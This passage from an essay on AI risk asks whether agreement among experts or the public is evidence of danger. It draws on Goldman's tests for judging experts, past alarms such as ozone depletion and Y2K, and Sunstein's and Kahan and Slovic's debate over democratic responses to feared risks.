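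4. Does either expert have interests or biases that might explain their view?
5. How often has each been right before?

Goldman was skeptical that the number of people who hold a view is, by itself, evidence for it. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, ten thousand followers are no better evidence that he is right than ten. Goldman thought experts' track records might be a novice's best evidence, because a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens.

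*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advises readers to examine both sides' reasoning for themselves. It treats the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature, which it finds alarming because the field's products are already powerful. That is a fair reply to anyone who takes disagreement as proof of safety. But experts in an immature field can also raise false alarms, and the supplement acknowledges that disagreement alone doesn't establish the book's thesis.

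Novices have difficulty judging the arguments because the two sides seldom disagree about anything one can look up. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk and on jobs, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The guests of one podcast aren't a representative sample, but the result suggests that more facts about today's AI would not settle the argument.

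Credentials also don't settle whether the concern is justified. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. Their award is evidence that they understand neural networks, but not that they can predict how governments and companies will use them. The relevant expertise also depends on the harm. A bank investigator probably knows more than any of the three about AI-assisted fraud, and a virologist more about outbreaks.

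A commenter on AI Impacts' list of arguments complained that AI experts had a terrible track record, since they had mostly dismissed artificial general intelligence and a few years earlier one could have claimed a near-consensus among them against AI risk. Another commenter replied that experts didn't have to change their minds, so it is still important evidence that many now think AI is quite risky. Both points seem right. The change of opinion is some evidence of danger, but the experts' recent confidence in the opposite view is a reason not to defer to them much.

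### Three past alarms

Lewis supports his objection with a list of alarms that came to nothing. Because the list includes only failures, it can't show how often alarms fail, but individual cases can help identify what to look for in other alarms.

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill many people that decade, but far fewer than he predicted. Farmers had begun to plant new high-yield crops, and India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. The forecast depended heavily on comparing a growing population with a food supply that seemed unable to keep up, and everyone who relied on that comparison was wrong for the same reason.

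In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. Satellite data confirmed the loss, and in 1987 measurements from research aircraft showed that ozone was low where chlorine compounds were high. Governments agreed that year to limit the gases. The chemists were right about the danger, though nobody had predicted such severe losses over Antarctica. The evidence came from laboratory chemistry, ground stations, satellites and aircraft, and the same error was very unlikely to have affected all four.

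The year 2000 bug arose because many older programs stored years as two digits and so might have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1. But the fault was real. In Sheffield, England, it caused a hospital computer to give more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. People who concluded that the danger had been imaginary could point to countries such as Italy that had prepared much less and also had few problems, but those countries benefited from repairs that software companies had made for everyone.

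The quiet New Year in 2000 is weak evidence about whether the Y2K danger was real, because we would expect the same outcome if the danger had been imaginary or if the repairs had worked. Any successful effort to prevent AI-assisted disasters will leave people similarly unsure whether the danger was real.

The evidence on AI-assisted hacking is beginning to resemble the evidence on ozone. It comes from simulated attacks, counts of exploited flaws and investigations of real break-ins, which are unlikely to share the same error. Estimates of the chance of extinction depend more on a few arguments that most of the people making the estimates have read.

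A warning can overstate the worst case and still be right about a lesser disaster. Lewis's list also includes a pundit who warned in 2019 of a coming pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis notes that COVID-19 killed 7 million in three years. That is still a terrible disaster, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. The warning may have overstated the number, but anyone who had acted on it would have been glad.

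### Widespread dismissal needs the same tests

If agreement among worried people proves little, so does agreement among people who aren't worried, because dismissal can cascade in the same way. If Ann and Bob had both declined to warn, Carol would have kept quiet even if her own evidence pointed to danger. People may also hide their fears to avoid looking foolish.

Leaded gasoline is an example. From the 1920s to the 1960s, most American research on its health effects came from a laboratory that the lead and car industries paid for, and its director maintained that ordinary exposure was harmless. Public health officials largely accepted his view. Counting experts would have been reassuring, but many of them relied on the same source. The consensus broke down after the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had no stake in the industry, published evidence in 1965 that people were carrying far more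 lead than was natural.

In the earlier example, one unconcerned person should lower your estimate from 20% to about 11%, a larger change than the rise to 25% for one concerned person. But the drop to 11% assumes the unconcerned person has looked into the danger. Someone who has never thought about it will be unconcerned whether or not it is real. The old near-consensus against AI risk may have included many such researchers, which would make it weaker evidence of safety than it appeared.

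Lewis's own dismissal does poorly on Goldman's first test. Most of his essay explains why people might believe in AI catastrophe, citing influences such as films about nuclear war and the economics of attention. Such explanations are reasons to give the believers' agreement less weight, but they don't address the arguments. He does better on jobs, citing a long record of new technologies creating more work than they destroyed. That record is evidence for his view, although the pattern may not hold for a technology that can also do most of the new work.

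### May a democracy act on a fear that might be mistaken?

Even if public worry isn't evidence of danger, it might give a government a reason to act. Citizens in a democracy are entitled to decide many things without proving to experts that they are right, and these may include which risks to live with.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is wary of relying on shared concern. In *Precautions against What?* (2005), he argues that precautions create dangers of their own, and that people often choose which dangers to guard against by how easily they come to mind. Kuran and Sunstein had already proposed giving civil servants more protection from mass demands for new rules, and setting up a scientific database to make people less dependent on popular misconceptions. Sunstein thinks a government should respond to citizens' values but not to their factual mistakes, and that cost-benefit analysis helps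 it distinguish the two.

Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues replied in 2006 in a review called *Fear of Democracy*. Slovic's research had found that people judge a risk by more than expected deaths, including whether it is voluntary, whether they can control it and whether it falls unfairly on some groups. Kahan's research suggested that people's beliefs about the facts of a risk reflect their views of a good society, so that a dispute over guns or nuclear power is partly a dispute about how to live. If so, a government that dismisses public fears as mistakes may be overruling people's values without admitting it. Kahan and Slovic wanted public debate that would let people with different values accept the same facts, but they did not conclude that every popular fear should become law.

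Sunstein's distinction is clear in simple cases involving AI. Someone who thinks AI-assisted fraud already kills more people than cars is wrong about a fact, while a preference for a human judge, even one who makes more errors than a machine, expresses a value. Many cases involve both, but a government can learn something by giving people accurate information and seeing whether they still want a proposed measure. For example, Coleman and colleagues' training in expected value lowered people's estimates of the chance of extinction but not the priority they gave to preventing it. This suggests that their priorities did not depend only on how likely they thought extinction was.

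The democratic argument is strongest when the majority bears the burden of its own caution, for example when voters accept higher taxes to fund inspections. It is much weaker when the burden falls on other people. In 1942 many Americans feared sabotage by Japanese Americans, and the government imprisoned about 120,000 people, most of them US citizens, which was unjust despite its popular support. Banning a useful medical system because most voters dislike AI needs better evidence of danger than making its developer report accidents.

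### Do intermediate risks need agreement less?

Expert agreement matters most when there is no other evidence. Banks record their fraud losses, so we don't need a poll of researchers to find out whether losses rose this year. We can also soon check forecasts of next year's losses against the actual figures, so Goldman's test of track records works. AI Impacts' counterargument has much less force here, since it is mainly about speculative events more than five years away.

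People also seem to disagree less sharply about nearer harms. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs about existential risk, compared with 37% of pairs about jobs. An optimist who thinks AI will create new work and a pessimist who thinks it will hurt young programmers can both be right, and they might support the same help for those programmers.

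This advantage shrinks as the disasters get larger. Pandemics have precedents, but there is no record of AI-assisted ones, so estimates of how much AI adds to the danger still depend on expert judgment. For the worst intermediate disasters, in which billions die and civilization takes centuries to recover, there is hardly more feedback than for extinction. Assessing these risks therefore still requires considering both how far experts agree and what might make their agreement misleading.

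Researchers can improve such judgments by testing the same experts on smaller questions that have answers within a year or two, such as how many serious break-ins AI agents will carry out or how well novices using the latest models will do in a laboratory. Success would not prove that an expert can forecast an outbreak with 100,000 deaths, but repeated failure would be a good reason to disregard their forecasts. Some of the larger forecasts can soon be checked directly, since the five years that Saeri and colleagues asked about end in late 2030.
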